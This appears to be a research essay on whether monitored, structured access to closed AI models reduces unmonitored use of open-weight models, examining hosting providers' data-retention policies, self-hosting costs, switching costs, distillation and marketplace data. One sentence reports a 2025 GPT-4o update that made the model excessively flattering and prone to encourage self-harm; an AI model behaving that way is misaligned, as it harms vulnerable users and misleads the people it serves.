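# Does structured access to AI models reduce unmonitored use of open-weight models?

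## What structured access is, and which uses escape monitoring

Structured access lets people use an AI model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, or on a cloud partner's, and users send requests through a service that limits what they can do and prevents them from copying or freely altering the model. The opposite is to publish the model, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, where nobody else can monitor its use. Some AI governance proposals assume that people who get good terms from the controlled service have less reason to download a public model, so less use happens where nobody can watch for misuse. Good terms here include a way to adapt the model, deeper access for researchers, and privacy guarantees for businesses. Whether this assumption is true depends on the users, and on some distinctions that the words "open"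 and "closed" tend to blur.

### Weights and degrees of access

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next step is access through an application such as a chatbot, followed by access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. At all of these steps, the weights stay with the developer and its cloud partners, and the model counts as closed.

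An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Meta restricts Llama's use through its licence and withholds the training code, whereas a fully open release would include the data and code and put no limits on use. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, because the developer can't see how people use the copies they download, whether or not the training data was released too.

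### Where the idea comes from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines structured access as a controlled interaction between user and model, which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use, intended or not, and to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The first aim depends on the second, because a refusal that the developer has trained into a model does little to prevent harmful use if the user can retrain the model to drop it.

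The definition rests on the observation that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on a file of weights, and on the right computer they can also run it. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the user gets the tool without ever holding the file. Releasing only part of the information works badly by comparison. Researchers at Microsoft who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had full use of the model. A developer that runs the model as a service has finer control, since it can vet customers, monitor what they ask, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

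Shevlane also recognized that users would lose the freedom to modify a model and study its internals. He hoped better interfaces would let cloud services "recoup some of the advantages of open source software". A customer could fine-tune a model through the service while the developer vetted the changes, and a researcher could submit an analysis tool for the developer to run. He left open how a provider could respect users' privacy while monitoring them for misuse, a problem that providers and their business customers were still arguing over in 2026.

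*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests less risky ways to serve three aims of publishing a model (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over the technology). For evaluation and safety research, it suggests research APIs, with more freedom to fine-tune for people the developer trusts, and gated download, in which vetted recipients get the weights to run on their own hardware. For new applications, it suggests plugins that the developer or an auditor reviews before publication. The paper concedes that such methods "do not necessarily cover all losses from not open-sourcing", and that a recipient of a gated download might leak the model. By Shevlane's definition, gated download is barely structured access, since the recipient has a copy of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar measures for frontier models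 that pass a safety threshold, with downloads only for credentialed researchers and environments where people can work with a model without access to its raw weights.

These arguments concern what a developer should do with a model it has not yet released. If the developer keeps the weights private, nobody else can run that model on their own hardware. Assuming that users will choose the closed service is a separate and stronger claim, because other developers have already published capable weights. Bengio and colleagues put the best of these less than a year behind the leading closed models. Even if all of Shevlane's arguments are right, users may still choose open weights over the closed service.

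### Four routes to a model

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. In hosted inference, a company runs the model on its servers and sells the results. Companies do this with both open-weight and closed models. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware that the user controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both rented cloud machines and a user's own, but the difference matters here because someone other than the user owns a rented machine. These distinctions give four main routes to using a model. In the table, "deployer" means the person or organisation that runs the model.

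| Route | Who can see requests | Who can block a request | Who can cut off the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or the cloud company serving the model, within its privacy terms | The same company | The same company |
| Open-weight model on a hosted service | The host; the developer sees nothing unless it is also the host | The host | The host, but the user can go to another host or download the weights |
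| Open-weight model on rented machines | The deployer; the cloud company sees billing and hardware use | The deployer | The cloud company, but the deployer can keep a copy of the weights |
| Open-weight model on owned machines | The deployer | The deployer | Nobody |

On the first route, the provider sees a good deal by default. OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to enforce its policies. Those logs exclude customers whom it approves for zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after answering. Automated checks still run on these customers' requests. But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the checks examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a plan spread over many innocent-looking questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention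 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different policy at Anthropic, a 30-day retention rule for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. ZDR therefore reduces the monitoring of a closed model but does not end it, and the provider can still refuse a request or close an account.

Monitoring of hosted open-weight models varies even more. Bedrock, the hosted-model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers both open-weight and closed models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company stores traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. It stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some enterprise customers. The gpt-oss exemption covers only storage. AWS may still run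 automated abuse detection across Bedrock, and it can suspend a customer's access to any model there.

Other hosts have different rules on storing prompts and outputs. Together AI, which serves open models, stores neither for new organisations unless they turn storage on. It does keep usage records such as timestamps, model names and counts of tokens, the word-sized units of text used to measure and price usage. DigitalOcean does not pass requests for the models it hosts back to their creators and generally does not store them, but in batch jobs it keeps policy-violating content for up to a year as evidence. Google is stricter. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, some open-weight models fall under "safety retention", which OpenRouter defines as a tier where the host may keep prompts and responses only to prevent abuse. For its own models, Google may keep flagged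 prompts for up to 90 days.

How closely use is monitored depends on the host's policy and very little on the licence for the weights. A request to an open-weight model whose host retains data for safety can leave more of a record than a request to a closed OpenAI model under zero data retention (ZDR). It would therefore be wrong to count all use of open-weight models as unmonitored, but the mistake is easy to make when the available statistics break down use by model and not by host.

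A cloud company can learn some things about customers who run models on its rented machines. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), it has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware runs, from which it can probably tell training from inference and work out how much computing a customer has used. It cannot establish finer details without access to the customer's code and data. AWS has designed its product to prevent that access. Its *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS system or employee can log in to the host machines or read a customer's memory, and AWS extends the promise to data that customers send to a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. Cloud companies can still cut customers off, and Heim and colleagues want them to act as enforcers by doing so, but they have in mind developers with computing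 bills in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who rents a few GPUs to run a published model spends far less.

Not every rented machine has to work this way. AWS reserves the right to run automated classifiers on the inputs and outputs of models that customers build with Nova Forge, its service for customising Amazon's own models, and deploy on its SageMaker platform (AWS, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*). It can do this because it controls the software around the model. A tenant who brings downloaded weights controls that software instead, and can leave the classifiers out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external safeguards trivial to disable.

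When people run a model on their own hardware, there is no hosting provider to monitor them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the sources of information a developer still has: patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, modified versions that people share in public, and watermarks or fingerprints that are hard to keep intact once users hold the weights. None of these shows who is doing what on a particular machine. The developer also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

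Cost limits this last route, at least for the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the GPUs to run DeepSeek v3 would cost at least $256,000, not counting servers, while a small model distilled from the related model R1 (trained to imitate it) would run on a personal computer. For most people who want a large model to themselves, renting hardware is the realistic choice.

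Unmonitored deployment here means use that no party other than the deployer can both observe and stop. A model on an ordinary rented machine qualifies because the cloud company can stop it but cannot see what it is doing. A model at Together AI does not qualify because requests pass through the host's systems, where the host could inspect them even if it keeps no record of them. The definition also covers many well-run systems. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may log every question its doctors ask, but the use is still unmonitored because no outsider could step in. Self-hosting and unmonitored deployment therefore overlap almost completely. They differ where an outside party, such as a regulator or a security contractor, has live access to the logs and the power to halt the system.

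### The question as a counterfactual

*U*₁ is the amount of unmonitored deployment that exists with the closed providers' offers in place, and *U*₀ is the amount there would be if those offers were absent or worse. The assumption is that *U*₀ is larger than *U*₁, and the size of the gap, *U*₀ − *U*₁, is what matters for policy. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison, which they call "marginal risk", the extent to which releasing a model raises risk above what existing models and other technologies already pose. The comparison here is between having and not having an offer of access, rather than a model release.

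Nobody can observe *U*₀, and *U*₁ is hard to measure because the use is unmonitored. Counting the customers of a fine-tuning service does not help much, because many of them might otherwise have used a rival closed model or a hosted open-weight one, or not fine-tuned a model at all. The closest to direct evidence is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare behaviour before and after a change imposed from outside, such as a provider suddenly withdrawing an offer.

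Even a large fall in unmonitored use could leave harmful use unchanged. Suppose ten of 1,000 unmonitored deployments are harmful, and better privacy terms draw 200 deployers to a closed service. If all 200 are banks and engineers with confidential files, unmonitored deployment falls by a fifth but harmful deployment does not fall. There is good reason to expect something like this, because a provider can offer to protect the data of a bank that self-hosts for privacy, but a monitored service cannot satisfy a fraudster who self-hosts to avoid being watched. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and that the worry is the highly motivated minority.

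Some misusers are less determined. The same paper argues that when platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, even though copies survive elsewhere. People deterred by a little inconvenience may also choose whatever is most convenient, and if that is a closed service, the provider has a chance of catching them. Structured access therefore probably has some effect on harmful use, though a proportionally much smaller one than on self-hosting as a whole.

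If a provider stops keeping logs to attract firms that would otherwise self-host, it also stops keeping them for every other customer who qualifies, including those who would have stayed anyway. Unmonitored deployment could then shrink while the provider sees less of what its customers do.

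## The economic argument: substitution, switching costs and the value of owning the weights

A better offer from a closed provider reduces unmonitored use only if it attracts people who would otherwise run a model themselves. Economists measure this switching with the diversion ratio, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define it as the fraction of consumers leaving one product after a price rise who switch to a particular substitute. Conversely, when a closed provider improves its offer, the diversion ratio from self-hosting is the share of its new users who used to self-host.

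Conlon and Mortimer show that a change in quality reveals diversion, as a price cut does, provided it doesn't make the product better for some people and worse for others. Structured access can fail to meet that condition. A fine-tuning service that comes with identity checks attracts some users and puts others off, so the net gain in users doesn't show how many joined and how many left.

If an offer gains *G* users and the diversion ratio from self-hosting is *D*, the fall in unmonitored deployment, *U*₀ − *U*₁, is roughly *G* × *D*. *G* depends partly on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought for a one per cent change in price, which researchers have estimated from marketplace data. *D* is harder to estimate because providers usually don't know what their new customers did before.

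### A worked case

Suppose that, of 1,000 people who use language models, 700 use a closed API, 200 use open-weight models on a hosted service and 100 self-host. The closed providers then improve their offer and gain 100 users. If these users come from the other two groups in proportion to their size, about 33 of them are former self-hosters. But if self-hosters care strongly about control, perhaps only 10 of them switch and the other 90 new users come from hosted open-weight models. Self-hosting therefore falls by a third in the first case and by a tenth in the second, even though the closed providers gain 100 users in both.

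Proportional switching is a common assumption because it follows from the logit model, a standard formula for predicting choices among products. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use logit to model how software developers choose a foundation model. The formula treats all alternatives as equally close substitutes. According to a slide deck on demand estimation, *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone*, even elaborate models predict too little switching between the closest substitutes and look too much like plain logit. The closest substitute for a closed API is probably a hosted open-weight model, since both take requests over the internet, charge by the token and require no hardware. The true number of departing self-hosters is therefore more likely to be below 33 than above it.

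Two other groups lower the share of self-hosters further. Some of the 100 new users may not have used a language model before. If 40 are newcomers, only 20 of the other 60 are self-hosters, even with proportional switching. Others may come from rival closed providers. If two closed companies have 350 users each and only one improves its offer, its 100 new users come from a pool of 650, and only about 15 of them are self-hosters. Vassallo found the same problem in a linear model of demand, where estimates based on market share are much too high when they leave out customers who would leave the market. He also found cases where they are too low. A closed service built for self-hosters, such as one that runs inside the customer's own cloud account, could draw far more than a third of its users from them.

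So structured access has no single value of *D*, because *D* depends on the particular offer. In Conlon and Mortimer's analysis, people differ in how likely they are to switch to each alternative, and the kind of change determines who responds. A price cut moves people who care about price, while a privacy guarantee moves a different group. Withdrawing access entirely forces every user to choose again, including loyal ones who would have stayed through a small price rise. In data on car purchases, Conlon and Mortimer found that second choices, meaning what people would do if their first choice were unavailable, understated the share who would give up buying a car by around 30% compared with small price changes. Evidence from providers that have withdrawn access may therefore not apply to modest improvements.

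None of this reduces harmful use if the misusers stay put: five misusers among 100 self-hosters would simply become five among 67.

### What self-hosting costs

The simplest way to improve an offer is to charge less, and how much that matters depends on what self-hosting costs. For a rented machine, the cost per million tokens is

1,000,000 × *H* / (3,600 × *r* × *u*)

where *H* is the hourly price of the machine, *r* is the number of tokens it can process per second and *u* is the share of that capacity in use. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Since the rent is the same whether the machine is busy or idle, halving *u* doubles the cost of each token.

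Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, is a current example. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives one rental company's list price as $2.73. For *r*, SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens per second per GPU for OpenAI's open-weight model when each user receives 50 tokens per second. That figure includes both prompt and answer tokens, in a ratio of eight to one.

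| Share of capacity in use (*u*) | Cost per million tokens at $2.74 an hour | Cost per million tokens at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.08 | $0.11 |
| 50% | $0.17 | $0.22 |
| 25% | $0.34 | $0.44 |
| 10% | $0.85 | $1.09 |
| 1% | $8.48 | $10.93 |

An API that charges *p* per million tokens is cheaper than self-hosting when *u* is less than 1,000,000 × *H* / (3,600 × *r* × *p*). Clarifai, a hosting company, has advertised gpt-oss-120b at $0.16 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. At that price, a self-hoster paying $2.74 an hour has to keep the GPU 53% busy to break even, and one paying $3.53 has to keep it 68% busy. These thresholds are approximate because the averages may assume different mixes of input and output. An H100 rented all month costs about $2,000, which would buy 12.5 billion tokens from Clarifai.

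Most organisations would struggle to reach 53% utilisation. Staff who work eight hours a day for 22 days a month work 176 of the month's 730 hours, so a machine that only they use can't exceed 24% unless the firm stops paying for it outside those hours. If maintaining the system also takes $5,000 of engineers' time each month, the break-even volume rises to about 44 billion tokens, nearly twice what a single H100 can process.

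Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how cost changes with load by running Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on an H100 at $6.98 an hour. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten, and $0.31 with the machine saturated. These figures count only output tokens, so they are not directly comparable with the table, but the pattern is the same. The cheapest setting was not practical for a live service, because the slowest one per cent of users waited more than seven seconds for the first word. Patil also warns that the GPU's own software can report high utilisation while the machine does very little useful work, so a self-hoster can easily overestimate *u*.

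Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, reach a stronger conclusion about an older GPU, the A100, running models of similar size. At $3.07 an hour, they put break-even at 3.7 billion tokens a month against an API charging $0.60 per million, and at 14.9 billion against one charging $0.15. They estimate that the machine can process only 288 million tokens a month, so on price alone it could never pay for itself. The 288 million figure looks much too low. It implies about 157 tokens per second at 70% use, yet their own tests show 200 simultaneous users each receiving at least 20 tokens per second, or more than 4,000 in total. At the same 70% use, that would come to about 7.6 billion tokens a month, enough to make the A100 cheaper than the $0.60 API but not the $0.15 one.

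Self-hosting is less economical for the largest open-weight models. SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 4,021 tokens per second per GPU for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia's newer B200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour for that GPU in late November. At those figures, the formula gives $0.66 per million tokens at full load and $6.58 at 10%. A server with eight of these GPUs costs about $55,600 a month, however much it is used. Buying the hardware is also expensive. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) lists $240,000 of hardware for the earlier Kimi K2, with a capacity of 507 million tokens a month. Spread over three years at that capacity, the hardware alone costs about $13 per million tokens.

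Closed models cost far more than hosted open models comparable to gpt-oss-120b. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists API prices from July 2026, including $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for xAI's Grok 4.5, and $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At eight input tokens per output token, these average $2.44 and $7.78 per million tokens. Running gpt-oss-120b on an H100 breaks even on cost with Grok 4.5 at less than 4% of the GPU's capacity, and with GPT-5.6 Sol at little more than 1%. The closed models are more capable, and many customers will pay for that, but a self-hoster who is satisfied with gpt-oss-120b would not save money by switching to one.

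Price cuts by closed providers therefore look like a weak way to reduce self-hosting. People who self-host at low volume could already save money by using a hosted open-weight model, but they choose not to. Presumably they have other reasons, such as those Olympio and colleagues mention, which include control over response times, customisation and keeping data in a particular place. People who self-host at high volume pay so little per token that Grok 4.5 would have to cost over 90% less to match their costs. Between these groups are users who need a better model than any they can afford to run, and a price cut might persuade them to switch.

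### Switching costs in both directions

A user who would be better off elsewhere may still stay, because moving takes time and money and carries some risk. Taboga lists what ties customers to the big American closed providers. Their chat histories, and the personalisation built on them, do not transfer easily. They have configured coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, given them permissions and connected them to the systems that test and release software. They have also set up connections, with credentials and access rules, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Finally, they have integrations with other companies' applications, collections of prompts, and internal tests tuned to a particular model's behaviour.

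Most of these switching costs discourage existing customers from leaving structured access for open weights, but they are not prohibitive. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers who make such a move don't have to host the model themselves, because hosted services also offer DeepSeek's models.

Self-hosters also face switching costs. An organisation that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can't move the result to a closed provider that runs only its own models, so it would have to fine-tune and test a different model. Its engineers have built software around the current one, and its lawyers may have approved the arrangement because no data leaves the organisation. Jamison and Yu note that openness makes adapting a model cheaper but leaves the developer with the integration, debugging and upkeep.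 An organisation that has already done this work has a reason to keep using its model.

Owned hardware is the clearest case. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself at a million tokens a day, so an API should easily win over a light user who has not bought the card yet. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take less than ten months. Once a user owns the card, though, the relevant cost is electricity, which the paper puts at 0.1 to 0.5 cents per million tokens for short requests, far below any API price in the sources above.

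Because switching costs money in either direction, a firm's choice between a closed API and self-hosting depends partly on which it already uses. Suppose a firm plans two years ahead, and moving to the API would cost it $48,000 while moving to its own servers would cost $24,000. If it self-hosts now, it will switch only if the API is worth at least $2,000 a month more to it, whereas if it uses the API now, it will leave only if self-hosting is worth at least $1,000 a month more. The same API offer can therefore keep a firm that has never self-hosted but fail to win back an otherwise identical firm that has. Good API terms do more to prevent self-hosting than to reverse it, and firms that leave when terms are bad may not return when they improve.

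### The value of weights that nobody can take away

A closed provider can raise its prices, change its privacy terms, retire a model or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using that exact model whatever its developer later decides. The copy therefore has option value, meaning that being able to fall back on it is worth something even if the user never does.

Suppose a closed API is worth $120,000 a year more to a firm than self-hosting as long as the terms hold, but an abrupt change in terms would cost the firm $500,000 in lost business and hurried engineering. If the chance of such a change in a given year is *q*, the expected loss is $500,000 × *q*, so the API is the better choice only while *q* is below 24%. If the firm believes *q* is 30%, the provider would have to make its service worth another $30,000 a year to make up for the firm's distrust, or persuade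 the firm that the risk is only 24%.

Improving the model doesn't reduce *q*, and it can increase a firm's losses when the service changes, because the firm depends on the service more heavily. Reducing *q* requires commitments that the customer can enforce, such as fixed prices, a long notice period before a model is retired, or weights held by a third party who releases them if the service ends. Taboga counts contractual guarantees among the advantages of the big closed providers, because a bank or hospital wants someone it can hold liable, and it has no such party when it downloads a model.

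A provider can credibly promise not to raise prices for three years, but it cannot match every benefit of owning the weights. If it promised never to refuse service, it would give up the control that is the point of structured access and have no more power over misuse than the publisher of an open-weight model. So no offer that preserves this control will satisfy users who self-host because they do not want anyone to be able to stop them, including some with lawful reasons.

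A firm can hold the option without self-hosting, which weakens the option argument. It can use the closed API every day and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. If the reserve costs $30,000 a year to maintain and limits the loss from an abrupt change to $50,000, then at a *q* of 20% the total expected cost is $40,000, compared with $100,000 for a firm with no reserve. In this example, the reserve is worth having once *q* exceeds about 7%. Such a firm downloads weights but hardly uses them, so download counts overstate self-hosting. It could also move to unmonitored use very quickly if its provider broke a promise.

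Owned weights also lose value as better models appear, and no one is obliged to publish the next generation. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its costs to the developer, and infer that companies publish weights mainly for longer-term gains. If those gains don't appear, companies may stop publishing weights, leaving today's self-hosters with outdated models.

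### How structured access could increase open-weight use

Better closed access could also lead to more use of open weights. With an API, a company can find out which tasks a model handles well, write its prompts and collect examples of good answers without buying any hardware. Taboga treats internal test suites as a switching cost because companies tune them to one model, but the same tests let a company check quickly whether an open-weight model would do. As the company's use grows, renting its own server can become cheaper than paying for an API. At Clarifai's price, a billion tokens a month costs $160, far less than the $2,000 rent on an H100. Twenty billion costs $3,200, and a single H100 can just about handle that volume. Better APIs therefore bring more companies to the point where running their own servers makes sense, including some that might never have started that way.

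Copying is the more contentious route. A developer can send large numbers of questions to a closed model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. If it then publishes the weights, the closed service has helped improve the open alternative for everyone. In February 2026, Taboga reports, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed roughly 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. Moonshot reported the same strengths for its Kimi K3 model in July, but has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. Taboga describes the claims as contested, and no court has ruled on them.

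He also gives two reasons to doubt that copying works as well as people assume. The first concerns long tasks. A model trained on another model's answers sees only the situations that its teacher got into, so when it makes its own mistake, it ends up in a situation its training never covered and hasn't learned to recover. If it has a chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With an ε of 1%, that is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Models trained by reinforcement learning practise tasks and receive rewards for success, so they learn from the situations that their own mistakes create. The second reason is that providers now hide or summarise the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy, and throttle accounts that appear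 to be extracting data.

Taboga does not consider either point decisive, and the first has a weakness, because a developer can copy answers to get started and then use its own reinforcement learning to teach recovery. That stage need not be expensive. According to one account that Taboga cites, DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on computing for it when training R1. An imperfect copy may also be good enough for a firm that wants to summarise contracts on its own servers, since that doesn't require a model that can finish a hundred-step programming task.

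The effect of copying on unmonitored use depends on how much sooner it makes good open weights available. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that capabilities spread even without copying, because training keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If copying saves an open-weight developer a few months, it adds a few months of unmonitored use at the new level of quality. That added use could still exceed the use that the same API prevents by winning over self-hosters, in which case *U*₁ would exceed *U*₀. Stricter vetting of accounts would make copying harder, but it would also make the service less attractive to the legitimate users it is meant to win over.

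### The precedent of open-source software

Free software is a rough historical test of how a costly product competes with one that anyone can copy. Open-source programs such as Linux spread during the 1990s, and commercial vendors feared that they would wipe out profits. Three decades later, as Taboga points out, both kinds of software are in use and both make money.

His explanation begins with differences among users. Open source suited organisations that had the necessary engineers and wanted to inspect and change their software, avoid per-user licence fees or avoid depending on one supplier. Most other customers wanted a finished system with support. Vendors responded by selling services around their software, and later by adopting open source themselves, as Microsoft did when it began to support Linux on its cloud. Cheap components also made the market grow. Free web-server software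 helped to create the commercial internet, which then created demand for proprietary databases. If AI follows the same course, better closed services will mostly compete for customers who never wanted to run their own systems, so self-hosting will persist and the diversion ratio from it will be low.

The parallel with free software has limits. Taboga notes that companies produce open-weight models through expensive training runs and publish them for strategic reasons, without a community of volunteers behind them. Jamison and Yu add that Linux users could improve the program directly, whereas people who build on an open-weight model contribute mostly through applications and fine-tuning data, which its developer may use in the next version. A company could also install another copy of Linux on a computer it already owned at almost no expense, but a large model needs costly GPUs that sit idle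 much of the time. Self-hosting should therefore be less common for AI than it was for free software.

The most important difference is that proprietary software in the 1990s also generally ran on the customer's own machines. A company that bought a commercial database received a copy, and the vendor could not watch what the company did with it, just as Linux's developers could not watch their users. Competition between open and closed software is therefore weak evidence of whether people will accept monitoring in exchange for a better product. The later rise of cloud computing is better evidence. Amazon built a large business by running open-source database engines that it did not own, for customers who could have run them themselves. Those customers chose hosting because it was convenient, and they could get it without switching to a closed product.

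## What marketplace data show about closed and open models

The best public record of how people choose between closed and open-weight models comes from companies that route customers' requests to many different models, mainly OpenRouter, Microsoft and Vercel. In 2025 their customers mostly chose closed models, at several times the price, even where an open-weight model did as well on tests. In 2026 much of the traffic moved to open-weight models, but most of the spending stayed with closed ones. All of this traffic is hosted inference, so the figures are indirect evidence about unmonitored use, through what they show about why users move and where they go.

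### Who is in the data

Developers can use OpenRouter to send requests to any of several hundred models and switch between them without rewriting much software. When several companies host the same open-weight model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price or speed. It publishes token counts for each model, which outside researchers have collected from its web pages. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the company's internal records. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter and two at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

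OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe them as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and at start-ups, and classify nearly half of recent tokens as programming. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT through its own app. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the total inference market.

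Microsoft's Azure cloud probably attracts larger and more established firms than OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, had daily records for each firm from July 2023 to June 2025, which OpenRouter's public pages don't provide. But Azure's customers had a narrower choice of models. Google's were absent, Anthropic's arrived only after the records end, and only OpenAI's were widely used. The Azure records are therefore good evidence of how a firm divides its work among models, but not of how it chooses between closed and open weights.

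Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs the AI Gateway, which carries tens of trillions of tokens a month between working applications and model developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports spending at list prices, ignoring discounts negotiated by large customers. Its open-weight share counts only four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It excludes requests to OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it understates open-weight use. The counted tokens all went to the companies that trained the models, and those companies could monitor them as a closed provider would.

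All three sources leave out self-hosters, subscribers to chat apps and firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers of OpenRouter and Vercel also probably switch models more than most users do, because they chose services built for switching. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. By contrast, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), which draws on the company's monitoring of its customers' systems, found that the most common model in March 2026 was still GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024.

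### The premium for closed models in 2025

Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and earned over 95% of the revenue, though they cost about six times as much as open models. (The average prices that Taboga quotes from the study, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, imply a ratio closer to eight.) Closed models scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks, and open models typically caught up within three to six months.

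Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching in every such case. The savings on OpenRouter would have been between $104 million and $146 million for 2025, or 57% to 80% of customers' spending there. Applying those percentages to three estimates of the whole market, which range from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, gives savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Nagle and Yue's preferred figure of $24.8 billion uses the smallest market estimate and a saving of about 70%.

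That is a big extrapolation from a platform with under 1% of the market. Calling this "savings" also implies that only price and test scores matter, which Nagle and Yue don't believe. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models may explain the choice, but their data can't separate these explanations.

Better terms for structured access would presumably keep more customers if they stay with closed providers because they trust the contracts and data protection, but the terms matter much less if customers stay out of habit. In either case, the cheaper option they turned down was another hosted model, so their choice is weak evidence of how people weigh a closed service against running a model on their own hardware.

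Demirer and colleagues measured the price gap differently, using 152 models to estimate how price varies with test scores, the length of text a model can take in, its age and its developer. The coefficient for being open was about −2 on a logarithmic scale, which means an open model cost about 87% less (1 − *e*⁻² ≈ 0.87) than a closed one that was alike in these respects. Elsewhere they give the gap as 90%.

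OpenRouter customers still mostly bought closed models, though the size of the majority is less clear. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but their weekly series climbs from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and returns to 25% by December. Aubakirova and colleagues report a share of about a third in late 2025. Open-weight models probably had between a fifth and a third of OpenRouter's tokens for much of that year, with a higher peak in the summer.

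Most firms in the Azure records depend heavily on one model. The share using a single model fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025, but even among firms that used several, most sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. A firm that relies on one model this heavily will probably ignore several slightly better offers and then move nearly all its work at once, rather than moving a little each time. This makes the effect of any single change in access terms hard to predict from past behaviour.

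### New releases as a test of substitution

Launching a better model improves a provider's offer, so a launch is a rough test of where new use comes from. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and studied three closed models released in that period. A new model has probably replaced an existing one if use of the existing model drops just as use of the new one rises, and has probably added to total use if use of the others holds steady.

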